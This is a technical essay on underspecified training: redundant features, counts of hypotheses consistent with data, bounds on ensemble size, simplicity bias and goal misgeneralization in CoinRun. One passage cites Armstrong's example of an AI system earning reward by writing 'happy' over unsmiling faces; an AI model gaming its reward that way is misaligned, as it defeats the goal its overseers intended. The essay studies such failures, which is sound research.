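# Small ensembles and the exponential number of feature combinations that fit the data

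## Redundant features and the hypotheses that training data leaves open

In supervised learning, a program derives a rule for labelling new inputs from examples that people have already labelled. The examples constrain the rule but seldom determine it completely. Suppose the examples are photographs of cows and camels, with every cow on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that looks only at the animal and one that looks only at the ground would both label every photograph correctly. Given a photograph of a cow on a beach, the first would label it "cow" and the second "camel", and nothing in the training set favours either answer.

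The example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona ran pictures of cows through a commercial tagging service. The service tagged a cow in a pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five tags described the water and the shore but included no animal. They also trained a classifier on pictures from wildlife cameras. It mislabelled 19% of new pictures from the camera sites it was trained on and 41% of pictures from other sites. Lighting differs between sites as well as scenery, so the background may not account for the whole gap.

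*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents a thought experiment about cows and camels in which the correlation between animal and background is strong but imperfect, with 80% or 90% of the cows standing in green pastures. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), the correlation is complete, so two quite different classifiers both reach perfect accuracy. The complete correlation is easier to reason about, because a rule then either fits every example or does not.

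### The terms, on four kinds of photograph

In this training set, the animal and the ground are *redundant features*, which are properties of the input that each predict the label, so the data cannot show which one matters. A *consistent hypothesis* is a function from inputs to labels that fits the training data. The *version space* is the set of all consistent hypotheses within a chosen class of functions.

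If we describe each photograph only by its animal and its ground, there are four kinds of photograph. A rule gives each kind one of two labels, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. The training data fix the labels of two kinds and leave the other two open, so 2 × 2 = 4 rules fit the data.

| Photograph | Animal rule | Ground rule | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass (in training) | cow | cow | cow | cow |
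| Camel on sand (in training) | camel | camel | camel | camel |
| Cow on sand | cow | camel | camel | cow |
| Camel on grass | camel | cow | camel | cow |

The strict rule answers "cow" only when both features point to a cow, and the lenient rule answers "cow" when at least one does. The version space has four hypotheses if the class contains every function of the two features, and two if the class contains only rules that use a single feature.

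A cow on sand and a camel on grass are *mixed inputs*, meaning inputs whose redundant features point to different labels. The *disagreement region* is the set of inputs on which at least two consistent hypotheses give different labels. Here it consists of those two inputs.

An *ensemble* is a finite set of trained models that all fit the training data, and a *member* is one of those models. If two members disagree about an input, that input must lie in the disagreement region. Agreement is much weaker evidence that an input lies outside it. For example, an ensemble might consist of the ground rule and the strict rule. These disagree about a camel on grass, but both label a cow on sand "camel". Someone who relied on their agreement would miss that the training data leaves the label of a cow on sand open.

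Real photographs have many thousands of pixels, and real training leaves some error, so Lee and colleagues use looser definitions. Their ε-optimal set contains every predictor in the class whose expected error on the training distribution is at most ε. If one picture in a hundred breaks the pattern of cows on grass and camels on sand, the ground classifier errs on 1% of pictures, so it is in the set when ε = 0.01 but not when ε = 0.005. They also count predictors as the same if they agree on every image in a chosen unlabelled collection, which avoids separately counting an enormous number of hypotheses that differ only on images outside it.

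### The same ambiguity in goals

Training can leave open which goal a system learns to pursue, as well as how it labels things. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes actions in an environment, and training strengthens behaviour that earns reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing such agents. The agent starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between. Only the coin earns reward. On every level of this kind, an agent that aims for the coin and one that aims for the right-hand end earn the same reward if they succeed.

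In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then put the coin in random places, which is the counterpart of putting a cow on sand. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally went past the coin.

The training data also fit at least one more goal, "reach the wall", because the coin always lay beside a wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable, and the agent kept running through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the same system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. A single training run had produced two different proxies for the coin, one in the part that chooses actions and one in the critic.

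Scores can hide this. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more often than a baseline that cycled at random through three rightward moves, which got it in 55.50%. Good results on levels like the training ones also don't show which goal an agent learned. In two of the maze tasks in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), every training method earned high returns on levels that do not distinguish the true goal from a proxy, including the methods whose agents pursued the proxy on levels that do.

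Placing coins at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the behaviour of Langosco's agents. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But both remedies depend on someone noticing that the coin's position is a redundant feature. Such features are easy to notice in a toy game but may not be in a large collection of images or documents, which is the main reason for wanting a method that finds the ambiguity by itself.

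### Why keep more than one hypothesis

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues named the problem inductive ambiguity identification in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, an early research agenda on AI alignment. They illustrate it with an old parable about an army network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones very well, until researchers found that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. They add a case from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory once had a classifier that sorted insects by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides, which changed from day to day. They want a classifier that can recognize that its training data contains no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask a person about that case.

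Keeping several hypotheses is one way to get there. Taylor and colleagues describe a framework called KWIK, short for "knows what it knows", in which a learner holds a set of plausible hypotheses and answers only when all of them agree. Otherwise it outputs a special symbol, and a person supplies the label. Run on the four rules in the table, such a learner would answer for cows on grass and camels on sand and stop at both kinds of mixed input. Suppose a person then labels a cow on sand "cow". The ground rule and the strict rule drop out. A second label, "camel" for a camel on grass, removes the lenient rule and leaves the animal rule alone. (Lee and colleagues need only one label, for a cow in the desert, because they have only the animal and ground classifiers in view.)

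A system with several hypotheses can act cautiously even when it cannot ask which one is right. Lee and colleagues cite a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain to treat it. A classifier that relied on the drain would do badly on patients who had not yet been treated. If one ensemble member detects the collapsed lung and another detects the drain, a hospital could refer a patient to a radiologist whenever either gives a positive result. Similarly, in a version of CoinRun where the level continues past the coin, an agent unsure whether its goal is to get the coin or to reach the right-hand end could collect the coin on the way and satisfy both.

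All of this assumes that the right hypothesis is in the set. KWIK's guarantees depend on this, and Taylor and colleagues note that efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple classes, such as small finite sets of hypotheses or linear ones in few dimensions. Neural networks belong to neither. The practical substitute has two stages. *Diversification* trains several models to fit the same labelled data while differing elsewhere, and *disambiguation* then chooses among them using a few new labels or other information. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, regard the first stage as the critical one, because disambiguation cannot select a hypothesis that none of the models has learned.

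### Simplicity bias

Ordinary training favours some of the hypotheses that fit the data over others. Neural networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps that reduce its error, tend to rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore the others, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed an extreme case using two-part images in which a handwritten 0 always appeared with a car and a handwritten 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks reached full accuracy using the digit alone. When the researchers shuffled the vehicle halves at random, the networks' outputs hardly changed, even though a network trained only on the vehicles could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time.

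More data of the same kind may not help, and an account by Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, makes it fairly clear why. They model a network as a learner that minimises

L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits it takes to describe a rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of bits per example that the rule wastes through imperfect prediction. To put invented figures on the cows and camels, let the ground rule cost 100 bits to describe and the animal rule 1,000. If a few cows stray on to sand, so that the ground rule wastes 0.1 bits per picture and the animal rule none, the totals are 100 + 0.1N and 1,000, and the animal rule wins once N passes 9,000. But if every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, D is zero for both rules. The totals stay at 100 and 1,000 however many pictures arrive, and the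 ground rule wins for ever.

In tests on coloured digits, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from feature to feature much as the formula predicts, even though real networks are not ideal compressors. In the same tests, the bias could also help by keeping a network away from complicated cues that were specific to the training environments.

One way to look for a second hypothesis is to train again from another random seed. This changes the initial weights and the order of the examples, but not the data, architecture or training method, which are what favour the simple feature. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) makes the general point that such an ensemble captures only the uncertainty that comes from randomness in training. Langosco's agents behaved alike across several seeds, and the ensembles that Shah and colleagues trained still relied on the simplest feature.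 However, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes models that differed only in their seed and did equally well on ordinary test data, yet diverged on harder tests. A new seed can probably move a network between hypotheses of roughly equal simplicity, but seldom to a much more complicated one. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) pushed ensemble members to represent their inputs differently from one another. This clearly beat ordinary ensembles on image classification, but Yunis found no version of the method that did so in language modelling.

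### What each member costs

Computation and storage limit how many members an ensemble can have, so it matters more which hypotheses those members hold. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which uses ensembles of networks in place of slow engineering simulations, notes that K members require K training runs, K stored models, and K predictions for every new case. Running the members in parallel saves time but no computation or storage. For a network of seven billion weights at two bytes each, one copy takes 14 gigabytes, five copies take 70 gigabytes, and a thousand take 14 terabytes.

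Ensemble members can share parts of a network to reduce the computation needed for training. Lee and colleagues train a single network with several output heads, each acting as a member, and report that a training step takes about twice the usual time and memory. However, the heads all rely on the same internal features, so none of them can use a property of the image that the shared part fails to extract.

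An ensemble of four members could cover the entire version space in the cows and camels example. The number of consistent hypotheses can grow exponentially with the number of redundant features, while each additional member takes about as much compute as the last. An ensemble of practical size will then leave out nearly all of these hypotheses, and its value depends on how few members are needed to serve the same purpose as the whole version space.

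## How many feature combinations fit the data

Suppose that every input has k features, each either 0 or 1, and that in every training example all k features equal the label. We can write an input as a pattern of k digits, such as 011 when k = 3. The training data contain only two of the 2^k possible patterns, all 0s with the label 0 and all 1s with the label 1. The other 2^k − 2 patterns are the mixed inputs.

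The cows and camels example is the case k = 2. The first digit describes the animal and the second describes the ground, and a 1 means that the feature suggests "cow". A cow on sand is then 10, and a camel on grass is 01.

In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) prove a theorem about the same case, in which an object's colour and shape both equal the label. They also built two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues, replacing the cars and trucks with coats and dresses in some of them. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) point out that much research on misleading correlations has relied on a few labelled examples that break the correlation. No such examples exist when the correlation is complete.

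In this notation, the four rules that fit the cows and camels are:

| Function | Label of 01 | Label of 10 | Rule for cows and camels |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | Animal rule |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 | Ground rule |
| x₁ AND x₂ | 0 | 0 | Strict rule |
| x₁ OR x₂ | 1 | 1 | Lenient rule |

### Counting the hypotheses class by class

With more features, the count depends heavily on which functions we allow.

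| Class of functions | Consistent hypotheses | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | k | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| ANDs of a non-empty subset | 2^k − 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| Monotone functions | Dedekind number − 2 | 4 | 18 | 166 | 7,579 |
| All functions | 2^(2^k − 2) | 4 | 64 | 16,384 | 1,073,741,824 |

The first row follows because each feature alone predicts every training label. An AND outputs 1 only when every feature in a chosen subset is 1. A set of k features has 2^k subsets, but the empty subset gives a function that always outputs 1, which is wrong for the all-0 pattern. That leaves 2^k − 1 ANDs, and the number of ORs is the same.

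A function is *monotone* if changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes its output from 1 to 0. For the cows, this means that more evidence for a cow never changes the output from "cow" to "camel". The number of monotone functions of k features is called a Dedekind number, and is 6, 20, 168 and 7,581 for k = 2 to 5. Only two monotone functions fail to fit the training data, and both are constant. A monotone function that outputs 1 for the all-0 pattern must output 1 for every pattern, and one that outputs 0 for the all-1 pattern must output 0 for every pattern. Subtracting these two functions gives the third row.

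The last row allows any function of the k features. Each of the 2^k − 2 mixed patterns can take either label independently of the others, so each pattern doubles the number of hypotheses.

To see what these functions look like for k = 3, suppose that every cow in the training set also stood under a cloudy sky and every camel under a clear one. The 18 monotone functions are then:

- the three single features;
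- three ANDs of two features and one of all three;
- three ORs of two features and one of all three;
- three of the form "a and (b or c)", such as "the animal is a cow, and either the ground is grass or the sky is cloudy";
- three of the form "a or (b and c)";
- the majority vote of all three.

The other 46 of the 64 functions are stranger. One of them returns "cow" whenever an odd number of features point to a cow. It fits the training data because either none or all three of the features point to a cow in every training example. It returns "cow" for a cow on sand under a clear sky, but "camel" for the same cow on grass under the same sky.

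A network is very unlikely to learn a rule like that, and simplicity bias makes it less likely still. The last row therefore includes many hypotheses that ordinary training would probably never produce. The first row is too narrow, because it leaves out the strict and lenient rules, which are quite natural. Which row is relevant depends on the functions that the training method can learn, and for neural networks nobody can determine those from the architecture alone.

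The number of functions that fit the data also depends on the number of labels. Pagliardini and colleagues coloured handwritten digits, giving each of the ten digits its own colour. There are 10 × 10 = 100 combinations of colour and shape, and the training data contain 10 of them. A function can assign any of ten labels to each of the other 90, so 10^90 functions of colour and shape fit the data, and only two of them use a single feature.

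### Weighted votes

The class of *weighted votes* lies between the ANDs and the full set of functions. A weighted vote gives each feature a weight, which can be negative, adds up the weights of the features that are 1, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. The last layer of a typical network classifier works this way on the features that the earlier layers extract, so this is probably the most relevant class for a network that has already extracted all k features.

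All four functions for k = 2 are weighted votes. With both weights at 1, a threshold of 1.5 gives the AND and a threshold of 0.5 gives the OR. For k = 3, 33 of the 64 consistent functions are weighted votes. These are the 18 monotone functions and 15 that give one feature a negative weight, such as "x₁ and (x₂ or not x₃)", which has weights of 2, 1 and −1 and a threshold of 1.5. The odd-number rule is not a weighted vote.

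From k = 4 onwards, some monotone functions are not weighted votes either. Take "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)":

1. It answers 1 for 1100 and 0011, so the totals for these two patterns must both exceed the threshold. Together they exceed twice the threshold.
2. It answers 0 for 1010 and 0101, so their totals together are at most twice the threshold.
3. But each pair of patterns uses every weight exactly once, so the two sums are equal, which is a contradiction.

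Mathematicians have studied the number of weighted votes since the 1960s, under the name of threshold functions. Xie (2026), in *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval*, proved that as k grows, the number of such functions approaches

2 × C(2^k − 1, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The base-2 logarithm of this is about k² − log₂(k!) + 1. For large k the first term dominates, so the number of weighted votes grows as 2 to the order of k². *Polynomial threshold functions, hyperplane arrangements, and random tensors* (2018) gives earlier bounds with the same leading term, placing the logarithm between (1 − 10/log k) × k² and k². That lower bound is positive only once k passes about 22,000, though, so it has no force for a realistic number of features. Xie's formula also describes a limit and can be well off for small k. For k = 3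 it gives 70, while the exact number is 104.

These totals include functions that do not fit the training data, but discarding those does not change the k² term in the logarithm. Suppose we take any weighted vote that is not constant and swap 0 and 1 in every feature that has a negative weight. The result has no negative weights and is still not constant, so it outputs 0 for the all-0 pattern and 1 for the all-1 pattern, and therefore fits the training data. We can choose which features to swap in only 2^k ways, so at most 2^k weighted votes can lead to the same result. If T is the number of all weighted votes, at least (T − 2)/2^k of them fit the data. Discarding the rest therefore lowers the logarithm by at most about k, which is small compared with k².

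### What "exponential" refers to

The classes are far apart by k = 10:

- There are 10 single features and 1,023 ANDs.
- There are between 2^43 and 2^80 consistent weighted votes. The lower figure combines the argument above with a bound by Yajima and Ibaraki, which Xie quotes and which puts T at 2^53 or more. The upper one follows from a classical bound of the early 1960s.
- There are more than 2^252 monotone functions. Exactly 252 patterns have five 1s and five 0s. A function can give these any labels at all and still be monotone, as long as it answers 0 for patterns with fewer 1s and 1 for patterns with more.
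- There are 2^1022 functions in all.

So it is misleading to say without qualification that the number of hypotheses grows exponentially with the number of redundant features. Ten redundant features give ten single-feature hypotheses, and an eleventh adds one more. The explosion comes from combining features. An eleventh feature roughly doubles the number of ANDs, while the number of all functions goes from 2^1022 to 2^2046. (How many ensemble members any of this calls for is a separate question, because one member may serve in place of many hypotheses.)

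The class also determines how much a new label helps. Suppose k = 5 and someone labels the mixed input 00111. If only single features are allowed, a label of 1 leaves three hypotheses and a label of 0 leaves two. If all functions are allowed, either label leaves 2^29, or 536,870,912.

In the worst case, a label with two possible values rules out at most half of the remaining hypotheses, so the number of labels needed is at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of hypotheses. For ten features, four well-chosen labels are enough to identify a single feature. Ten are enough to identify an AND, using the ten patterns in which exactly one feature is 0. Each pattern's label is 0 exactly when the AND includes that feature. An arbitrary function needs all 1,022 labels, and weighted votes need at least 43 in the worst case. Someone who already knew the right weighted vote could usually convey it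 with fewer labels than someone else would need to discover it, since Xie shows that about 2k labelled examples are enough on average to tell one weighted vote from all the others.

### What counts as one feature

All these counts take k as given, but it isn't obvious how to count the features of a photograph. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, gave an example in the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Each training image shows two handwritten digits, one above the other, which are either both 0s, labelled 0, or both 1s, labelled 1. A person sees two redundant features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But every piece of either digit also predicts the label, including the upper left curve of the top 0 and its upper right curve. For a classifier there are hundreds of features, and Armstrong regards the choice of two as a human judgement about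 which ones matter.

He proposes looking at unlabelled data to see which features vary separately. If the unlabelled images include many with a 0 above a 1 or a 1 above a 0, the useful features are the top digit and the bottom digit. If they include images in which the left half of the top digit has changed but the right half has not, other features are useful.

To find k, we can list each feature's values on all the unlabelled images. If two features have identical lists, we merge them into one, because they always vary together in that collection. Some features would vary together in any collection. For example, *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) mentions a model that uses both a person's age in years and their age in days.

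Suppose, to pick a round number, that the double digits have 200 stroke features, 100 in each digit. Without merging, k = 200, which gives 200 single-feature hypotheses and about 1.6 × 10^60 ANDs. What is left after merging depends on the unlabelled images:

- If they show only matching digits, all 200 strokes merge into one feature. Then k = 1, and only one hypothesis fits the data.
- If they also include a 0 above a 1 and a 1 above a 0, the strokes form two groups. Then k = 2, with two single features, three ANDs, and four functions in all.
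- If some top digits also join the left half of a 0 to the right half of a 1, the top group splits in two. Then k = 3, with three single features, seven ANDs, 18 monotone functions and 64 functions in all.

Features that count as distinct can still produce hypotheses that count as the same. Suppose the only mismatched images show a 0 above a 1 (the pattern 01). These images distinguish the top digit from the bottom digit, so k = 2 and there are four consistent functions. But on this pattern "top digit" and "top AND bottom" both answer 0, while "bottom digit" and "top OR bottom" both answer 1. Lee and colleagues treat predictors as the same if they agree on every unlabelled image, so only two hypotheses remain under their convention. More generally, a collection with m kinds of mixed input can distinguish at most 2^m hypotheses, however many features there are.

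Real handwriting makes this harder. Some people leave a gap in the upper left of a 0, and others make the lower curve so faint that a detector misses it. Eight kinds of irregular image could in principle give all 200 strokes different lists, because eight binary values make 2^8 = 256 possible lists. A strict merging rule might then merge almost nothing. Armstrong's condition is that the classifier should be shown *a lot* of mismatched digits, which suggests ignoring rare differences between features, for instance by merging two features if they differ on fewer than 1% of images. But then the first feature may qualify to merge with the second, and the second with the third, while the first and third differ on nearly 2% of images. Deciding what counts as a feature therefore still takes some human judgement.

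### Copies, noise and the share of models that fit

Many hypotheses can fit the data without making up a large share of the class. Among all functions of k redundant features, the share that fits the training data is one quarter for every k, because the data fix two labels and each label halves the number of functions that fit. But the share can change in practice. Semenova and colleagues estimated the share of decision trees whose error was close to the lowest they found on a breast cancer data set. It rose when they added copies of relevant features and fell when they added noise. Merging identical features would remove exact copies, so such a rise need not mean that the models make more varied predictions.

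### When merged features come apart later

Merging hypotheses that look identical on the unlabelled data is safe only if those data resemble the data the system will later be used on. Two strokes that always go together in a clean collection may separate on a smudged form, and the merged hypotheses would then give different answers. The proof of Pagliardini and colleagues' theorem similarly requires unlabelled data in which colour and shape occur in different combinations.

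A system's own actions can also separate features. In another of Armstrong's examples, an AI system earns reward for images of smiling people. Those images all have the word "happy" written on them, and the images of unsmiling people have "sad". While the expression and the word always match, they merge into one feature. If the system then learns to change the text on the images it produces, it can write "happy" over an unsmiling face, and k goes from 1 to 2.

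## The argument that a handful of members cannot represent them

An ensemble of five or ten members obviously cannot contain every hypothesis when thousands or billions fit the data. A few well-chosen members might still stand in for the rest. The argument that they cannot goes as follows:

1. The training data contain many redundant features.
2. Any combination of those features that fits the data could turn out to be the right rule.
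3. An ensemble represents a hypothesis only if at least one member labels new inputs in nearly the same way.
4. Whoever trains the members does not know which hypothesis is right, so the ensemble has to represent all of them.
5. Therefore, the number of members must grow exponentially.

Lee and colleagues defend something close to premises 2 and 4. They say the training data give no sufficient reason to prefer one near-optimal predictor to another, so our beliefs should cover the whole set as fully as possible. They link this to the principle of maximum entropy, which is to spread belief over every possibility that fits the available information. They also admit that the size of the set makes it very hard to cover.

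Benoit and colleagues give the clearest published statement of the conclusion. If a network can express any labelling function, the training data determine its labels only on the training inputs. With q classes and n new inputs, that leaves q^n possible labellings, so "one might need to find exponentially many hypotheses" before one of them comes close enough to the truth. Twenty new inputs have about a million possible labellings with two classes and 10^20 with ten.

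This version counts inputs, while premise 1 is about features. The two are connected because k redundant features produce up to 2^k − 2 kinds of mixed input, and an unrestricted function can label each kind separately.

### How many members a close match takes

Suppose there are two classes and n new inputs. Let a member count as close to a labelling if it differs from it on at most a fraction e of the inputs, where e is no more than one half. We can then find a minimum number of members by counting:

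1. There are 2^n labellings to cover.
2. Each member is close to V of them, where V is the number of ways to change at most en of its labels.
3. M members are therefore close to at most M × V labellings, so M must be at least 2^n / V.
4. To bound V, imagine changing each label at random with probability e. Any particular set of j changes has probability e^j × (1 − e)^(n − j). Among sets of at most en changes, this is never less than 2^(−nH(e)), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the binary entropy.
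5. The probabilities of these V sets add up to at most 1, so V is at most 2^(nH(e)).

Steps 3 and 5 together imply that the ensemble needs at least 2^(n(1 − H(e))) members. For e = 0.1, H(e) is about 0.469, so with n = 100 the minimum is 2^53.1, or about 10^16. Counting V exactly gives a somewhat higher minimum.

| Wrong labels allowed out of 100 | Minimum from the formula | Minimum from the exact V |
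|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7 × 10^15 | 6.5 × 10^16 |
| 25 | 480,000 | 3.5 million |
| 40 | 8 | 36 |
| 50 | 1 | 2 |

Any member and its exact opposite are enough for the last row, because every labelling matches one or the other on at least half of the inputs. The enormous numbers therefore come from requiring a close match.

Even five redundant features give 30 kinds of mixed input and 2^30 consistent functions. If a member may be wrong on up to three of the 30 kinds, it can represent 1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060 = 4,526 functions, so an ensemble needs at least 237,239 members to represent all 2^30.

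All this assumes that any labelling is possible. A smaller class can contain exponentially many hypotheses and still need far fewer members, because many of its hypotheses may be nearly the same. For example, ten features have 1,023 ANDs and 1,022 kinds of mixed input. Suppose each kind is equally common and we want a 90% match. An AND of four or more features outputs 1 on at most 63 kinds, and the AND of all ten outputs 0 on every kind, so that one member matches every AND of four or more features on at least 93% of the kinds. Only 10 + 45 + 120 = 175 smaller ANDs remain, so 176 members are enough. With k features, the same construction takes roughly k³/6 members when k is large, which grows much more slowly than 2^k.

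So the conclusion doesn't follow from the number of hypotheses alone. Many of them must also lie far apart on the inputs that matter.

### Diverse members that all score at chance

When an ensemble can't cover every labelling, making its members as different as possible does not guarantee that one will be close to the truth, as Benoit and colleagues show in Proposition 2. For n new inputs and two classes, there can be 2n − 1 hypotheses such that any two agree on at most half of the inputs, but none labels more than half of the inputs correctly.

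The proof uses a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of +1s and −1s whose rows are orthogonal, meaning that any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. Here each row is a list of predictions.

1. Take the n rows and their n negatives. Any two of these 2n lists match in half of their positions, or in none if one is the negative of the other.
2. Choose one list and note where it differs from the true labels.
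3. Reverse those positions in all 2n lists. This turns the chosen list into the truth and leaves the number of matches between any two lists unchanged.
4. Remove the truth. Each of the remaining 2n − 1 lists matches it on half of the inputs or on none.

Suppose n = 4 and the new photographs show one cow followed by three camels, so the true labels are 1000. The list 1111 differs from this in positions 2, 3 and 4, so we flip the labels in those positions in every list.

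| Row or its negative | After reversing positions 2, 3 and 4 | Correct labels out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 1000 (the truth, removed) | 4 |
| 1010 | 1101 | 2 |
| 1100 | 1011 | 2 |
| 1001 | 1110 | 2 |
| 0000 | 0111 | 0 |
| 0101 | 0010 | 2 |
| 0011 | 0100 | 2 |
| 0110 | 0001 | 2 |

Seven members, any two of which disagree on at least half of the photographs, do no better than a coin toss.

Benoit and colleagues state the proposition for any n, but an n × n Hadamard matrix can exist only when n is 1, 2 or a multiple of 4. The proposition is false for n = 3, because it would need six labellings, counting the truth, with no two agreeing on more than one input. A set of labellings that meets this condition has at most four members.

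The proposition describes a worst case, in which the truth is the one list that the ensemble lacks. If the ensemble keeps all 2n lists, at least one of them matches the truth on more than half of the inputs. The truth is a list of n +1s and −1s, and the squares of its inner products with the n rows add up to n², so at least one inner product has size √n or more. That row or its negative then matches the truth on at least (n + √n)/2 inputs. With n = 100, training 200 very different members guarantees only that one of them labels at least 55 inputs correctly.

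Benoit and colleagues conclude that ensemble members must be both diverse and biased towards hypotheses that generalise. The argument is most open to challenge on this point, because real training does have a bias of some kind.

### What training actually produces

Premise 1 depends on how we count features, which is partly a human judgement. Premise 3 sets a higher standard than some uses of an ensemble require. Premise 4 holds for an ensemble that is trained once and then left alone. If a person can label a few inputs along the way, a system could hold one hypothesis at a time and replace it whenever a new label contradicts it. This helps only when the class of hypotheses is fairly simple, because learning an arbitrary function requires a label for every kind of mixed input.

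Premise 2 seems to me the weakest point for a different reason — it treats all combinations alike, and training does not.

 

Suppose that training from a random seed produces hypothesis i with probability pᵢ. The entropy of this distribution is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits, and 2 raised to the entropy is the effective number of hypotheses. If N hypotheses are equally likely, the effective number is N, and it is lower if some are more likely than others. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a die, whose entropy falls when it is loaded. A die that shows a six half of the time and each other face a tenth of the time has an effective number of 4.5 faces.

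The effective number can be tiny compared with the number of hypotheses that fit. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a small network a million times to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and compared the trained networks on 100 test images. About 10^30 labellings of those images were possible, but a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the probability. The networks mislabelled about two images on average. Two networks with two errors each can differ on at most four images, so a single network would usually come within ten labels of any other. The covering bound requires 10^16 members at the same n and e, but only because it includes labellings that training almost never produces.

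Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, offer an explanation based on functions of seven binary inputs. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible patterns, which left 2^64 functions that fit. Choosing among these at random does no better than chance on the other 64 patterns. The number of functions that take K bits to describe grows roughly as 2^K, but the probability that a network with random weights computes any particular such function falls roughly as 2^(−K), so the two effects cancel. When the researchers weakened this preference for simple functions by drawing the initial weights from a wider range, the networks generalised much worse on simple targets.

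Neither experiment set up redundant features, and the digit test images resembled the training images, so the networks' predictions had little room to differ. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) provides a closer test. It trained small language models from 80 random seeds on sentences that supported two rules for forming questions, one based on grammatical structure and the other on word order. With some mixtures of sentences, the models' scores on a test that separates the rules clustered near 0% and 100%, so most models had learned one rule or the other. In one comparison, six-layer models split in this way, but three-layer models' scores clustered around 70%, which suggests that smaller networks may blend the rules.

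*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that, on ordinary text, larger models trained from different seeds became more alike in their predictions late in training, while smaller models never did. The paper did not test mixed inputs, but if the same holds for them, the effective number of hypotheses may fall as models grow.

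### When the bias excludes the right hypothesis

A small effective number of hypotheses makes it easier to represent what training produces, but does not make training any more likely to produce the right hypothesis. Suppose training produces one hypothesis 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 2^100 others. The entropy is about 1.08 bits, so the effective number is only 2.1, even though any of the 2^100 others could be correct.

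The cow and camel example shows how this could happen. Suppose again that the ground rule takes 100 bits to describe and the animal rule 1,000, which are invented figures. If probability fell exactly as 2^(−K), training would find the ground rule 2^900 times as often. The ensemble would match the learner's distribution over rules almost perfectly, but it would never recognise a cow on a beach. Real networks do not follow the formula this exactly, but the simplicity bias experiments show an error in the same direction.

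Mingard and colleagues found the same limit in their seven-input experiments, where networks with the strong preference for simplicity also did poorly on very complex targets. They cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that every learner does equally well when averaged over all possible targets. Bias can still be useful, because that average includes a vast number of targets that nobody would ever meet, but it helps only if it suits the task. Benoit and colleagues saw this when diversified members followed the learner's bias closely and still scored near chance.

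In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on language models that propose hypotheses in words or symbols. They chose problems for which they could list every hypothesis that fits, and usually asked for as many proposals as there were hypotheses. In one task with 160 valid causal diagrams, every proposal from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 fitted the observations, but the models found only 58% to 72% of the diagrams. Even 160 independent draws, each equally likely to be any valid diagram, would find only about 63% on average.

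In a task about logical formulas, none of the seven models found a valid formula with more than three operators. When the researchers asked for formulas of each length in turn, four of the models found some of these longer formulas, and Grok 4 found 17% of them. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Proposing a formula also differs from training a network, but both produce simple hypotheses in place of complicated ones that fit equally well.

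The bias can also change with the training data. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), image networks relied less on a texture if it predicted the label less reliably early in training. Later training on data where the texture was a good predictor quickly reversed this effect. Someone could use the effect to reach hypotheses that ordinary training neglects, but they would first have to know which cue to weaken.

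So the objection does not refute premise 2. It changes the question from how many hypotheses fit the data to which of them are plausible, and the learner's preferences are only partial evidence of plausibility.

### Collecting features one training run at a time

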